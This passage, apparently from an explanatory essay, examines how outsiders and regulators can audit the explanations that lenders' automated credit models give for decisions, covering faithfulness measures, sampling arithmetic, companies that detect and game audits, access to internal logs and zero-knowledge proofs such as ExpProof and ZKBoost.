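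Stock phrases are easier to test because each may cover thousands of people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes two measures. Consistency is the share of people given the same explanation who also got the same decision. Sufficiency is the share of people the explanation applies to, whether or not they were given it, who got that decision. Estimating consistency to within five percentage points takes a random sample of around 400 people who share the explanation. Only sufficiency is useful for credit denials, since everyone who receives a denial notice has been refused. Measuring it requires records of approved applicants, which outsiders rarely have.

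### Correct but uninformative

An explanation might reveal very little about the system even if an outsider could confirm that the company had computed it correctly. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that would have made the same decision about a person and discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, meaning roughly that its models can fit fewer arbitrary patterns.

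Many common explanations fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. Counterfactual explanations fail for smooth functions in general, and SHAP values fail for decision trees of unlimited depth. A model that is irregular enough can match the explanation for one applicant and behave in almost any way for others.

An explanation becomes informative if the company also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for everyone with similar data. For example, a bank that advises an applicant to raise her balance to $14,000 could guarantee that any higher balance would also be enough, at any age up to 40.

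Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such additions would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. Their standard may be too strict, since the article concerns a single decision, which a counterfactual can help explain without revealing much about the model. The finding is a more serious problem for a regulator who hopes to learn how the whole system behaves by collecting explanations.

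### Sixty checks or three hundred

The arithmetic is much kinder to an auditor who can recognise a faulty explanation, such as an examiner who has both the notice and a reliable record of the decision. If a share p of explanations are faulty, the probability of finding at least one in n random checks is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a lender's explanations are faulty, an outsider who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one faulty explanation. The total number of explanations hardly matters, so 60 checks work about as well for a lender with ten million refusals as for one with ten thousand.

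| Share of explanations that are faulty | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula applies when an auditor finds no faults. If 300 random checks turn up none, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Searching for incoherent pairs at random follows the same arithmetic. At the average rates in the German credit experiment, a 99% chance of finding a pair takes 107 attempts if all four hidden facts change, and 1,704 if only sex and marital status do. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.)

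These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognises only half, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one fault in 60 checks is 78%. An auditor who saw only notices like Ana's would find no faults, however many they checked.

The sample also has to be random. Suppose a lender's software gives wrong reasons only to people with short credit histories, and all the auditor's volunteers have long ones. The auditor could check three hundred notices, find them all correct, and learn nothing about the reasons given to people with short histories. Letting the lender choose the files would be even worse.

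### When the company recognises the audit

A company that can tell which queries come from an auditor can treat them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's ad repository. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

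A few altered answers can be enough. Godinot and colleagues study audits that compare approval rates between two groups, but a company could also prepare special explanations for an auditor. With 200 test cases from each group, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point. The auditor might include k cases whose true answers they already know. If the company changes m of the n answers, the probability of catching it is

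> 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the company can't distinguish a known case from the others. With 20 known cases that the company never recognises, an auditor would catch two changes among 400 answers less than 10% of the time.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that to detect altered answers, an auditor needs some prior idea of what the real ones would look like. For example, an auditor would be suspicious if an insurer quoted the same price for test homes on a flood plain and on a hill.

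Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit cases in a much larger set. The company has to answer them all, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve only some of the answers, without revealing which. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. The procedure requires a regulator with the power to impose it. A company could also answer the whole set with a fairer system than the one it uses for customers, so the auditor still needs some cases with known outcomes.

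### Access to internal records

An auditor with access to past decisions can avoid much of this, because the company made those decisions before anyone knew which ones the auditor would select and so could not give them special treatment. The auditor can draw a random sample and test the stated reasons by rerunning the model, as the CFPB's examiners could probably have done with the car-loan lenders.

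An auditor can test the reason for a past decision only if the company logged the decision's inputs, model version, result and stated reason at the time. Without the version, the auditor might test a newer model. The company also must not have omitted or falsified entries. Customers can help by giving the auditor their notices to check against the log. But a matching entry doesn't prove that the reason is true. Citi's employees chose false reasons themselves, and Glovo's record of a dead rider's account listed only "other" as the reason.

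What an auditor can detect also depends on the kind of access they have. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), outputs and test queries may miss manipulation altogether; code and training data can expose direct edits to a model, but catching a company that picked a convenient model from many equally accurate ones also requires a plan registered in advance. In the EU, trade secrecy doesn't prevent a regulator or court from examining such material.

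Some questions are hard to answer even with full access. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) considers a lender that approves a loan because of the applicant's stable income and low debt. A recent default would overturn the approval, and a verified guarantor would restore it. An auditor might want to know whether a given set of facts settles the decision whatever else emerges. For approvals, no known method answers this quickly in every case, even with the decision rules written out. In Li's small examples, which included credit data and had 6 to 12 yes-or-no facts, exact checks were feasible and two to four facts were enough to settle the decision.

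*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact SHAP values, or provable bounds on them, for neural networks, and handles larger problems than earlier exact methods could. An auditor could use it to check a lender's estimated values, but not to decide which reference profile the lender should have used.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shifts most of the computation to the company. To detect a discrepancy of size g in a model's statistics, the auditor runs the model on about 1/g records instead of 1/g². For a discrepancy of 1%, that is on the order of 100 records instead of 10,000, but the auditor still has to collect all 10,000 and send them to the company.

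### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography offers a way to check an explanation without seeing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two established tools. A commitment is a short string that a company publishes to bind itself to a particular model without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the company carried out a calculation correctly, again without revealing the model. For a loan application, the procedure works like this:

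1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The settings of the explanation method are public or committed in the same way.
2. The applicant sends their data and a random number.
3. The bank combines that number with a random number of its own, to which it has already committed, and uses the result to generate artificial applicants similar to the real one. Neither side can pick convenient examples.
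4. The bank runs the model on these applicants and uses LIME to fit a simple formula to the results. It returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

In tests with 300 artificial applicants, the bank's computation took at most about 1.5 minutes and the applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds. The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. A variant that first searches for the nearest applicant with the opposite decision took almost five minutes.

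This prevents the bouncer's trick, because the same committed model has to produce both the decision and the explanation. But it doesn't prove that the explanation method is faithful. LIME performed poorly on complex models in FinRegLab's tests of credit explanations, and a valid proof would show only that the bank had run LIME correctly. The proof also doesn't help if the company has trained the model so that its explanations look harmless, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge.

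One suggestion is to add a proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that the model came from running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. This would rule out later edits to the model, but it would not show that the company had chosen its training data fairly.

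These proofs also cover only what the software does. If an employee overrules the model and refuses the applicant for another reason, the proof will still be valid, but the explanation will describe the model's decision instead of the employee's.
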